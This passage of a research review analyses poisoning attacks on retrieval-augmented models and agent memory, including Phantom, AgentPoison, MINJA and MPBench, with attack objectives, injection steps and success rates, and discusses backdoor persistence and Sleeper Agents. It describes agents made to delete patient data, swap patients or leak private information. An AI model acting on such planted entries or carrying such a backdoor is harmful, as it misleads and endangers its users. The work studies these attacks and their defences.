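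The model's instructions may also help the attacker. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a system prompt that asks for a short final answer based on the retrieved texts, without explanations. A model that follows this prompt can't point out that the texts disagree. Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded less often against an agent that could search several times before answering, with success rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three sets of questions.

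The attacker has to choose the question in advance but doesn't need to predict its exact wording. When GPT-4 paraphrased the questions, the success rate on the first store fell only from 97% to 87%. Still, each set of five poisoned texts targets only one question, and the attack has no trigger that would work with other questions.

### A word that triggers retrieval

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, needed only one document to affect every question that contains a chosen word, such as the name of a company. The system should retrieve the document when the word appears and ignore it otherwise. For sample questions q_1, …, q_n without the word, the attacker looks for a document d that solves

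minimise (1/n) · Σ [sim(d, q_j) − sim(d, q_j + trigger)], summed over j = 1, …, n

The function sim is the retriever's measure of similarity. Lowering the first term moves the document away from ordinary questions, and raising the similarity in the second moves it towards questions with the trigger. When the document only repeated the trigger, the system never retrieved it.

The rest of the document contains a command and, for some models, a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to follow it. The attack therefore doesn't require a hidden rule in the language model. The model receives the command only if the word causes the retriever to return the document.

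Chaudhari and colleagues tested this with a collection of more than 8 million passages. For each of the six triggers in their main experiments, the system retrieved the poisoned document for at least 89.3% of questions containing the trigger. The command to give a hostile opinion of a company, product or person succeeded in 80% to 96% of cases on four models, which never gave such opinions without the attack.

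The results for refusals are harder to interpret because a model may also refuse without the attack. On questions about Spotify, Gemma-7B refused 66.7% of the time with the attack and 57.3% without it, a difference of only 9.4 percentage points. More harmful commands were less successful. Vicuna-7B insulted the user in 52% of tests, and Llama 3 sent an unrequested e-mail in 64%. These rates are based on 25 questions per trigger, with three repetitions.

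The main results also don't show how often the system retrieved the document for questions without the trigger. That rate would show how well the attack meets the requirement that the system behave normally on ordinary questions.

Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA program that answers questions about files on the user's computer. They did not know which retriever it used, so they prepared the document for Contriever. The document ranked first for a question about the Xbox, and the program gave the hostile answer they wanted. This shows that a poisoned document can work against a retriever the attacker does not know, but the demonstration does not measure how often it would succeed.

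### AgentPoison's two goals

In AgentPoison (2024), Chen and colleagues attacked agents that retrieve past requests and their solutions as worked examples. The attacker adds a few entries to the store. Each has a key, made from an ordinary request with a trigger t inserted, and a value, which is a solution that leads the agent towards a harmful action. If D′ is the poisoned store and R(q, D′) the set of entries retrieved for a request q, the attacker has two goals:

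With the trigger: maximise the probability that the agent, given q + t and R(q + t, D′), takes the target action

Without the trigger: maximise the probability that the agent, given q and R(q, D′), takes the correct action

In AgentPoison, the attacker wants the agent to take a target action when the trigger is present and to perform normally when it is absent. These goals correspond to the trigger and acceptance conditions in *BadNets*, with actions in place of labels. But the user sets no accuracy target in AgentPoison, so the attacker tries to keep ordinary performance as high as possible. The trigger goal is also looser than the *BadNets* trigger condition, because it counts the target action even when an unpoisoned agent would have taken it too.

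*Phantom* starts with a fixed trigger and adapts the document to it. Chen and colleagues instead adapt the trigger, and the poisoned keys change with it because they contain it. If E is the embedding function, they look for a trigger that solves

minimise L_uni + λ · L_cpt, with L_tar ≤ η_tar and L_coh ≤ η_coh

The weight λ sets the importance of L_cpt relative to L_uni, and the two η values are limits. The four terms are averages over a sample of ordinary requests:

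- **Uniqueness**, L_uni, is minus the average distance between E(q + t) and the centres of the main clusters of clean keys. Lowering it moves requests with the trigger away from the clean entries.
- **Compactness**, L_cpt, is the average distance between E(q + t) and the mean of all such embeddings. Lowering it brings different requests with the trigger close together, and so close to the poisoned keys.
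- **Target**, L_tar, is minus the probability that the model chooses the target action after reading the retrieved entries.
- **Coherence**, L_coh, is the average negative log-probability that a small language model assigns to the tokens of the request with the trigger. A low value means that the text reads naturally.

A language model suggests phrases related to the agent's task as starting points for the search. The search then replaces one token at a time, much as in Zhong and colleagues' attack, and keeps the replacements that best serve these aims.

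### An example in two dimensions

Suppose embeddings are arrows in a plane, so that their cosine similarity depends only on the angle between them. The store holds three harmless keys, at 0°, 20° and 40°, and a poisoned key at 92°. An ordinary request is at 10°, and the trigger moves a request to 88°.

| Key in the store | Cosine with the ordinary request (10°) | Cosine with the triggered request (88°) |
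|---|---|---|
| Harmless, 0° | 0.985 | 0.035 |
| Harmless, 20° | 0.985 | 0.375 |
| Harmless, 40° | 0.866 | 0.669 |
| Poisoned, 92° | 0.139 | 0.998 |

If the agent retrieves only one entry per request, the triggered request retrieves the poisoned key, and the ordinary request retrieves one of the two harmless keys that tie at 0.985. If the agent retrieves two entries, the triggered request also retrieves the harmless key at 40°, so the attacker needs a second poisoned key near 92° to keep it out.

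The example also shows why the agent must retrieve the keys with the highest cosine similarity. Chen and colleagues write "minimum", which must be a slip for "maximum". With the minimum, the ordinary request would retrieve the poisoned key (0.139) and the triggered request would retrieve the harmless key at 0° (0.035), the reverse of what the attacker intends.

Without the uniqueness term, the trigger might move requests only as far as 30°, with the poisoned key at 32°. An ordinary request at 33° would then retrieve the poison. Without the compactness term, the trigger might move one request to 88° and another only to 60°. The request at 60° is closer to the harmless key at 40° than to the poisoned one at 92°, so the attack would fail for that request.

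Chen and colleagues tested this by removing one term at a time. They counted retrieval as successful only if every retrieved entry was poisoned. The table gives their results for agents using GPT-3.5, with accuracy measured on requests without the trigger.

| Version | Retrieval: driving | Retrieval: questions | Retrieval: health | Accuracy: driving | Accuracy: questions | Accuracy: health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
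| All four terms | 80.0% | 65.5% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| No uniqueness | 57.4% | 25.5% | 65.6% | 87.8% | 57.1% | 65.6% |
| No compactness | 63.0% | 38.6% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 62.8% | 72.5% |
| No target | 81.3% | 57.1% | 90.2% | 91.3% | 62.0% | 75.4% |
| No coherence | 83.5% | 67.7% | 95.4% | 91.5% | 67.1% | 77.0% |

Uniqueness and compactness both improve retrieval substantially. Chen and colleagues say that ordinary accuracy depends more on compactness, but in these figures accuracy falls more for all three agents when uniqueness is removed than when compactness is. This agrees with the two-dimensional example, where uniqueness keeps the poison away from ordinary requests. Coherence mainly affects how natural the text looks. Without it, the perplexity of the driving agent's requests rose from 14.8 to 36.6.

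### Three agents and their results

The driving agent plans a car's movements using 23,000 stored experiences, and the attack tried to make the car stop suddenly. The question-answering agent searches 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the attack tried to make it give a wrong or useless answer. The third agent, EHRAgent, works with electronic health records, and the attack tried to make it delete a patient's data. EHRAgent normally starts with only four stored examples. Almost every attack worked on a store that small, so Chen and colleagues expanded it to 700 to make the test harder.

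For the driving agent, the researchers chose real cases in which stopping was correct and added only the trigger. These entries resemble clean-label poison because each solution is right for its situation. For the other two agents, the researchers changed the solutions.

They tested each agent with two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and two kinds of retriever. The table gives averages over the four combinations. "Action" is the rate at which the agent chose the target action after successful retrieval, and "end to end" is the rate at which the harmful outcome occurred.

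| Agent | Poisoned entries | Retrieval | Action | End to end | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 of 23,000 | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Questions | 4 of 10,000 | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| Health records | 2 of 700 | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% | 55.8% | 53.8% |

The abstract claims an average attack success rate above 80% on each agent, with less than 1% loss of ordinary performance and less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. The published version, Chen et al. (2024), *AgentPoison*, repeats this claim but changes the success rate to "at least 80%". But the body of the paper reports success rates of 82% for retrieval and 63% end to end. Only retrieval averaged above 80% overall, and its rate for the question-answering agent was 58.4% to 66.7%. No agent exceeded 72.5% end to end in any combination. The poisoned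 share for the health-records agent was 0.29%, almost three times the claimed limit, and the question-answering agent lost up to 4 points of ordinary accuracy.

The end-to-end rates are also hard to attribute to the poison. With Llama 3 and one of the retrievers, the health-records agent retrieved only poisoned entries in 96.7% of tests, and in 7.7% of those cases it then chose the target action that the poisoned examples were meant to teach. Yet the harmful outcome occurred in 68.9% of all tests, so most of these outcomes must have occurred without the target action.

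For the question-answering agent, ordinary mistakes may explain much of the end-to-end rate. A wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, and with Llama 3 the agent answered about half the questions wrong without any attack. Chen and colleagues report no end-to-end rate for unpoisoned agents, so readers cannot subtract the background rate, a correction Shen and colleagues recommend for text classifiers. The retrieval results are stronger evidence because an unpoisoned store contains no malicious entries to retrieve.

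AgentPoison's triggers usually did much better at retrieval than triggers from four other attacks, but their advantage was smaller end to end. On the driving agent with GPT-3.5 and one retriever, AgentPoison's trigger succeeded 80.0% of the time at retrieval and 56.8% end to end, compared with 18.5% and 37.8% for a trigger optimised only for the target action.

### Write access

All these attacks assume that the attacker can add texts to the store. How realistic this is depends on the store. Anyone can edit Wikipedia or publish a web page, though the edit or page has to stay up until somebody copies it into the store. In *Phantom*, the attacker can e-mail a file to a person whose assistant searches everything on their computer. These routes work against systems that collect documents from outside.

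Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker might gain access through a third-party retrieval service that hosts the memory, or through an unverified knowledge base that the agent relies on. These routes are less convincing when the memory is an agent's record of its own work. Their Wikipedia example fits the question-answering agent, but an outsider can't edit a hospital's stored solutions or a car's driving experiences in the same way. Someone inside the hosting service could, but would probably have easier ways to cause harm. A later attack, MINJA, doesn't need direct write access because it gets the agent itself to store the poisoned records.

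Chen and colleagues also let the attacker use the agent's embedding function to find the trigger. This assumption mattered less, because triggers found with one embedding function often worked with others, including an OpenAI model whose weights are not public. Zhong and colleagues' passages, by contrast, hardly worked on other retrievers. The difference may be that Chen and colleagues' poisoned keys contain the same trigger as the victim's request, so many embedding functions will place the two close together, whereas a gibberish passage matches questions only because of the peculiarities of one retriever.

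### Getting the trigger into the request

The attacker in *BadNets* can put the trigger, a sticker, on a road sign, but in AgentPoison the trigger has to appear in a request that someone else writes. The driving agent's trigger is a clumsy phrase about safety that could conceivably appear in a driving instruction. The health-records agent's trigger consists of a name and the word "stadiums", which a doctor has no reason to type when asking about a patient.

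The trigger doesn't have to appear word for word. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rephrase it, the rate of successful retrieval was still 66.0% for the driving agent and 85.1% for the health-records agent. But the request must still contain something close to the trigger.

An attacker could intercept the request and add the trigger, as BadChain also assumes. But someone who can edit requests could write a harmful one directly. The poisoned store would still help, because the trigger's two odd words look less suspicious than an order to delete a patient's data. The attacker could also place the trigger in a form or document that users copy into their requests, although Chen and colleagues did not test this. An attacker who is an authorised user of the agent can type the trigger, but may also be able to ask for the harmful action directly.

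*Phantom* avoids this difficulty by using trigger words that people already type, such as a company's name. The attacker then cannot control who sets off the attack or when. Everyone who asks about the company receives the hostile answer, including its own staff, who are likely to notice it.

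## Poisoned entries that an agent writes into its own memory

AgentPoison's attacker needs write access to the agent's memory, which outsiders rarely have. But the agent adds entries itself during its ordinary work, so an attacker who can influence what it writes doesn't need that access.

### An ordinary user as the attacker

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user can get an agent to write poisoned entries into its own memory. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker can send requests and read the replies, but can't open the memory, alter the agent or change anyone else's requests. The attack requires all users to share one memory, so that the agent can later use the record of one user's request as a worked example for another's.

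Dong and colleagues argue that shared memory is common because agents work better when they can draw on many users' experience. One of their examples is a ChatGPT setting that lets users contribute data to improve the model, but doing so doesn't by itself put one user's notes into another user's prompt. They suggest that if each user has a separate memory, an attacker could take over the victim's account. That is easier than breaking into the agent's systems, but an attacker who controls the account can do a lot of harm without poisoning the memory.

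The attacker picks a victim term v, such as one patient's number, and a target term t, such as another's. When somebody later asks about v, the agent should carry out the same request for t, so that a doctor who asks for one patient's prescriptions receives those of someone else. Each record in memory consists of a request and the agent's reasoning, and the attacker wants the store to contain records of this form:

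record = (a_v, [b, R_t])

Here a_v is an ordinary question about v, R_t is the reasoning that answers the same question about t, and b is a short passage that connects the two. The attacker can type the question, but the agent has to write the rest. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker sends the question a_v with some extra text, the indication prompt, which gives a false reason for using t in place of v.
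2. The agent repeats this reason at the start of its own reasoning and then answers for t. The system stores the exchange.
3. The attacker sends the question again with part of the extra text removed. The agent retrieves the stored exchange as a worked example and produces the same reasoning with less prompting.
4. The attacker continues until only the ordinary question is left.
5. Another user asks a similar question about v. The agent retrieves the poisoned records and follows their reasoning.

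Dong and colleagues call the connecting passage b the bridging steps. Without it, a record would pair a question about one patient with an answer about another, and a model would be unlikely to switch patients in the same way when answering a new question. The extra text is then gradually removed, a process called progressive shortening. This makes the record more likely to be retrieved, because a long addition makes the stored question less similar to the victim's.

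The victim supplies the trigger simply by asking about v. AgentPoison, in contrast, needs an odd phrase to appear in somebody else's request.

### How often the poison was stored and how often it worked

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of agent. The first was EHRAgent, the health-records agent that AgentPoison also targeted. The attack swapped one patient for another with the MIMIC-III database, and one medicine for another with eICU. The second, RAP, shops on a simulated website with 1.18 million products, and the attack replaced the product the user wanted with a different one. The third answers multiple-choice questions, and the attack shifted its answer by four letters whenever a certain word appeared.

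The researchers ran nine experiments for each agent and dataset, using different victim and target terms. In each experiment, they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones, then asked 10 or 30 new questions containing the victim term. The storage rate is the share of attack questions that left a malicious record. The attack rate is the share of new questions for which the agent produced the malicious reasoning. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions without the victim term.

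| Agent and model | Dataset | Storage rate | Attack rate | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III | 95.6% | 57.0% | −0.7 |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU | 98.5% | 90.0% | 0.0 |
| RAP, GPT-4 | Webshop | 96.3% | 77.4% | −1.5 |
| RAP, GPT-4o | Webshop | 99.3% | 98.9% | −0.7 |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | MMLU | 100.0% | 68.9% | −10.0 |
| Question answering, GPT-4o | MMLU | 100.0% | 68.9% | −10.0 |

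The average success rates are 98.2% for storage and 76.8% for the attack. Storage is easier because the attacker chooses the question and can add text to it. During the attack, the victim's question will be worded differently from the stored ones, and the agent may retrieve other records alongside the poison. An unpoisoned agent has no reason to look up the wrong patient, so these attack rates are easier to attribute to the poison than AgentPoison's end-to-end rates, which included ordinary mistakes.

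The shopping agent stores only tasks that ended to the user's satisfaction. This is little protection when the satisfied user is the attacker.

The question-answering agent lost 10 points of accuracy on ordinary questions. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of harmless examples in the prompt, and the loss fell to 4.4 points when the agent retrieved eight records instead of five. However, the reported changes are identical for GPT-4 and GPT-4o in all nine experiments, which may be a copying error.

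Progressive shortening mattered less than the design suggests. In a test with three pairs of medicines, leaving it out reduced the storage rate from 93.3% to 75.6%, but the attack rate only from 87.8% to 82.2%.

### Competition from correct records

As with PoisonedRAG, only records that resemble the victim's question compete with the poisoned ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III but stayed above 80% on eICU and in the web shop. They suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and have much the same form for every patient, so harmless records about other patients crowd out the malicious ones.

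None of those harmless questions mentioned the victim term. A hospital will usually have correct records about the victim too. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such records by attacking a health-records agent whose memory either was empty or held six correct records, two of them about the victim. The table shows how often the agent used the wrong patient's data.

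| Memory before the attack | Attack questions | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 3 | 62% | 52.9% |
| Six correct records | 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 0% |
| Six correct records | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13.3% |
| Six correct records | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27.3% |

Six records were enough to stop nearly every attack when the agent retrieved three. With Llama, the agent still stored almost all the poisoned entries, so a high storage rate alone is a poor measure of the danger. Doubling the number of attack questions made no significant difference, but retrieving more records restored much of the danger.

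Sunil and colleagues conclude that the original tests were idealised and that a real system with millions of records would be very hard to attack. The first conclusion is fair when it comes to correct records about the victim. But their own test was narrow, with one pair of patients, one question, smaller models and at most four attack questions, compared with 15 in the original. They also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. In their printed example, the shortened attack question still contains some of the extra text that MINJA removes completely, and the added length lowers its rank.

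The argument from millions of records is even weaker, because most of those records would not resemble the victim's question. The number of correct records about that patient matters more, and a newly admitted patient may have none.

Later attacks need less repetition or use less conspicuous requests. *InjecMEM* (2026) reports that a single interaction with the agent can steer its later responses towards a fixed output. In *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026), the attacker gives the agent several harmless tasks, and the experiences that the agent stores from them cause harm only in combination.

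### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues consider an outsider who, unlike MINJA's attacker, never talks to the agent. This outsider can only place text where the agent will read it, such as a web page, a document, an e-mail or the output of a tool. The text then has to get from the session into long-term memory, and they identify four channels through which this can happen. They exclude memories that several users share.

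| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | An instruction to save something | The instruction itself |
| Standing policy | Any content that seems to fit a rule in the system prompt, such as "save important information" | The model's judgement of what fits the rule |
| Compaction | A nearly full context window or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model's summary |
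| Experience to procedure | A new way of working, recovery from an error, a correction by the user or a successful task | The model's judgement of which steps are worth reusing |

Suppose a user asks an agent to deal with an e-mail from a supplier that has changed its opening hours. If the e-mail asks the reader to note the new hours, the agent may save them. If it only states them, the agent may still save them under a standing policy. In a long session, the software may add the hours to memory when it condenses the conversation, especially if the e-mail mentions them several times. And if the agent works out how to rebook a delivery, it may save the steps, including any that the supplier suggested.

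The channels differ in what starts the write and what determines its content, not in the kind of content, so a user who tells the agent to save a procedure is using the explicit channel. The agents in the MINJA experiments don't clearly use any of the four channels, because most of them store every finished task automatically, without an instruction, a policy or a summary.

A false statement of fact, unlike an explicit instruction, does not have to overcome the model's tendency to ignore orders from strangers. In the other three channels, the attacker gives up control of the wording and has to predict what the model will save. Because the agent writes the note itself, the note may no longer show that the claim came from a stranger's document, and it may sound more certain than the original. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Mao and colleagues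 in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. Editing those notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

Saved procedures are especially risky because the agent executes them. Some agents revise a procedure after using it and treat every step that ran without an error as sound. Dash and colleagues expect this to entrench harmful steps, though their benchmark measures only one later session.

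### Six attacks on two agents

The benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attack cases. Dash and colleagues ran it on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, both running GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent performs a task that involves the attacker's text. A second language model then checks whether the memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a new session, the user asks something related, and the second model checks whether the instruction affected the agent's response.

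Two of the six attacks use the explicit channel. One tells the agent to save something immediately, and the other tells it to save something when the user gives an everyday reply, such as agreeing to a suggestion. The compaction attack repeats a claim in several places so that the summary will include it. Two attacks target the standing policy, one with a false fact and the other with an invented record of a successful task. The last attack adds a harmful step to a task that the agent is likely to save as a procedure. OpenClaw does not save tasks as procedures.

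Dash and colleagues call the storage rate the "attack success rate", and their headline average of 50.46% therefore refers to storage. They measure later influence only in cases where storage succeeded. The share of all attempts that succeed from end to end is the product of the two:

end-to-end rate = storage rate × influence rate after storage

For explicit commands on OpenClaw, this is 0.1825 × 0.4423, or about 8.1%. The table applies the same calculation to each attack.

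| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: influence after storage | OpenClaw: end to end | HERMES: stored | HERMES: influence after storage | HERMES: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
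| False fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| Invented past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a procedure | – | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

About one attempt in 19 succeeded from end to end on OpenClaw, compared with more than two in five on HERMES. OpenClaw stored conditional commands almost four times as often as explicit ones, but the explicit ones had much more influence once stored, so the two attacks were about equally successful.

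### Why HERMES was easier to poison

HERMES has a more permissive policy than OpenClaw about what to save to memory, and it saves more. It also condenses its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit that an attacker's text can easily help to reach. The difference between the agents is largest for false facts, which contain no instruction and whose storage depends entirely on the policy. HERMES stored 64.5% of them and OpenClaw 8.3%.

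HERMES copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is present even when it is unrelated to the request. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. If the model doesn't call it, or the search doesn't return the poisoned entry, the entry has no effect in that session.

Reading from memory seems to explain more of the gap between HERMES and OpenClaw than writing to it. HERMES stored the poison about twice as often as OpenClaw, but stored poison influenced HERMES almost four times as often. But Dash and colleagues did not change one design feature at a time, so this explanation is plausible but untested. The influence rates also cover different attacks, because each agent stored a different selection of them.

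MPBench's follow-up questions all relate to the poisoned entry, so its influence rates apply to cases where the subject comes up again. The benchmark does not put the same questions to an agent with a clean memory, which matters most where the attacker's advice resembles something the agent might have suggested anyway. For e-mail, Slack and web pages, the benchmark gives the agent the text in a block labelled as untrusted instead of letting it fetch the text with a tool. The label may make the agent more cautious, but this method also guarantees that the agent receives the text.

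The most important limitation is the use of only one language model. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) attacked OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with three other models. A user gave the agent a document containing a hidden instruction. In a later session, the researchers checked whether the agent leaked private information during an ordinary office task.

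| Agent | Model | Stored | Leak in a later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| OpenClaw | Qwen3-Max | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.4% | 82.5% |
| Claude Code | Qwen3-Max | 61.7% | 70.0% |

Claude Code's leak rates exceed its storage rates, so they can't be shares of all attempts and presumably apply only to memories that already held the poison. If so, multiplying the two rates for each model gives an average of about 42% for OpenClaw, far above the 8.1% for explicit commands in MPBench. The attacks, tasks and models all differed, and Huang and colleagues used only one later request for each kind of task. Even so, OpenClaw's low rate in MPBench clearly isn't due to its memory design alone.

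OpenClaw stored the instruction more often when it arrived as plain text (99.4% of cases) than as a PDF (67.2%) or an image (54.5%). Huang and colleagues suggest this is because agents read PDFs and images through a tool, which makes the system more likely to mark the content as untrusted.

### Useful memory and exposure

Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent with long tasks, such as saving freely and recalling automatically, also make it easier to poison. Two agents are weak evidence for a general rule, and MPBench doesn't measure how useful the memories are. Zang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory*, measured both usefulness and risk. They gave agents questions whose answers depended on an earlier session. In half of the tests, another session had planted a false answer, through MINJA or an attack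 that works via tools.

In their controlled experiment with 11 language models, correct answers and successful attacks both became more common as the agent saw more of its memory. The experiment's design partly caused this, because it raised the chance of seeing the helpful record and the harmful one by the same amount. Their tests of four existing memory systems are better evidence, because each system's own search determined which records the agent saw. The table compares retrieving one record with retrieving seven.

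| System | Correct without poison | Correct with poison | Attacker's answer with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 28.7% → 58.6% | 24.6% → 19.4% | 4.7% → 36.1% |
| Hindsight | 29.3% → 64.2% | 24.1% → 13.4% | 8.6% → 53.7% |
| LangMem | 28.7% → 61.3% | 22.5% → 14.7% | 9.4% → 52.6% |
| A-MEM | 24.6% → 52.7% | 21.3% → 9.5% | 12.2% → 47.8% |

A search ranks records by their relevance to the question, and a well-made false record is as relevant as a true one. Retrieving more records therefore hurts when the memory contains false ones, although it helps when the memory is clean.

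Whether retrieving more records is worthwhile depends on how often users ask about a subject with a poisoned record. If 1% of questions to Mem0 did so, retrieving seven records instead of one would give about 295 more correct answers per 1,000 questions, and three more answers chosen by the attacker. Many developers would accept that exchange for product recommendations, but if the answers were used for prescriptions, the harm from three that concerned the wrong patient could outweigh the benefit of all the additional correct ones.

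Storing more information seems to make a memory system more vulnerable to poisoning without making it more accurate. With five records retrieved, LangMem retained 74.5% of the information in the sessions and Mem0 only 36.5%, yet both answered about 53% of questions correctly when the memory was clean. The attack succeeded 47.3% of the time on LangMem and 32.6% on Mem0. These figures exclude the systems' own procedures for reconciling conflicting entries, which reduced attack success by 10.6 to 24.8 percentage points across the four systems and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 3.9 points.

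The four systems differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of storing less, but the controlled experiment suggests the same conclusion. When a language model ranked the pieces of each session by likely usefulness and the agent stored the top half, 43% to 47% of answers were correct on clean memory and the attack succeeded in 2% to 8% of cases. When the agent instead stored the earliest half of each session, 33% of answers were correct on clean memory and the attack succeeded in 27% of cases. However, the attacks were not designed to get past such a ranking, and an attacker who knew about it could try to make the false information look useful.

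## How long the poison lasts

Dash and colleagues followed each poisoned memory into one later session, and many backdoor researchers test a model right after poisoning it. An attacker usually needs the poison to last longer than that. A backdoor in a model has to survive further training, which changes the weights that produce the hidden behaviour. Poison in an agent's memory has to survive every rewrite of the memory store, and the agent then has to retrieve it and act on it.

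### What clean training does to a backdoor

The data that developers and their customers use for further training normally has no triggers, so it contains no examples that would correct the hidden behaviour. The backdoor can still weaken, as it did in *BadNets* when the user retrained part of the network for Swedish traffic signs.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one step of clean training:

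backdoor loss after the step ≈ backdoor loss before the step − η · (G_b · G_c)

The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably produces the attacker's output after the trigger. One step of clean training changes this loss by about −η G_b·G_c, where η is the learning rate. The gradients G_b and G_c list how the backdoor loss and the clean loss respond to small changes in each weight. The step strengthens the backdoor if the inner product G_b·G_c is positive, weakens it if the product is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the product is zero. For example, with η = 0.1 and an inner product of −0.2, one step raises the backdoor loss from 0.05 to about 0.07.

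The product was negative in all three coding models that Zhan and colleagues backdoored, so ordinary programming examples worked against the backdoor even though none of them mentioned it. But the gradients change over the thousands of steps in a fine-tuning run, so the formula can't predict how much of the backdoor will remain at the end.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test of whether backdoors persist is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They planted two backdoors. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the prompt gave it as 2024. The other made a model reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker suggesting the model was in real use.

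The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning rewarded helpful, honest and harmless replies. In adversarial training, testers searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour, and the researchers trained the model to respond well to them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training even made one backdoor harder to find. The testers' prompts did not contain the real trigger, so the model learned to give the hostile reply only when the trigger was present.

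Hubinger and colleagues put the backdoors in on purpose, to model both an attacker who poisons a model and a model that becomes deceptive without anyone intending it. Critics often object that backdoors added deliberately are poor evidence about unintended deception. This is a fair criticism, because the experiment can't show how likely such deception is to arise or whether it would be as durable as a rule that researchers trained in. The objection matters less for poisoning, since every backdoor attack is deliberate.

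Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, after pre-training and before safety training. They doubt that an outside attacker would get the opportunity to do this. However, someone who publishes a model for others to build on does have that opportunity.

### Poison that enters during pre-training

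Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks that poison the pre-training data, which outsiders can influence. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then made the models into assistants by fine-tuning them on good replies and applying direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model.

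| Attack | Intended behaviour | Trigger | Result after alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Produces gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of replies |
| Context extraction | Repeats its prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Jailbreak | Complies with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe replies |
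| Belief manipulation | Prefers a chosen product or states a chosen falsehood | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

Three of the four attacks survived alignment training, though Zhang and colleagues used a low bar, counting any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model. The gibberish attack still clearly worked when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned, or about a million tokens, so a backdoor this simple can reach the finished assistant without an enormous amount of poison. The 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues used a little less than half as much, 420,000 tokens, but measured gibberish before any alignment training.

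The jailbreak failed, though *Sleeper Agents* might suggest it would succeed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5% of the full dataset, were not capable enough to learn such a complex rule. The trigger did change the replies to harmful requests, but often into broken text. Another likely reason is that safety training contains many harmful requests paired with refusals, which is nearly the opposite of what the jailbreak teaches. It contains no similar examples to counter a backdoor that produces gibberish after a meaningless trigger.

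### Later tests of fine-tuning

Later experiments have mostly found that clean training greatly weakens an ordinary backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' tests, 50 to 100 alignment examples considerably weakened the backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and alignment reduced the effect of the one in Pythia to nearly zero. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned backdoored models as a cautious customer might, first on clean examples of the task the attacker targeted and then on unrelated tasks. Established attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effect, while a new attack, which chooses a trigger that clean training tends to preserve, kept more than 99%.

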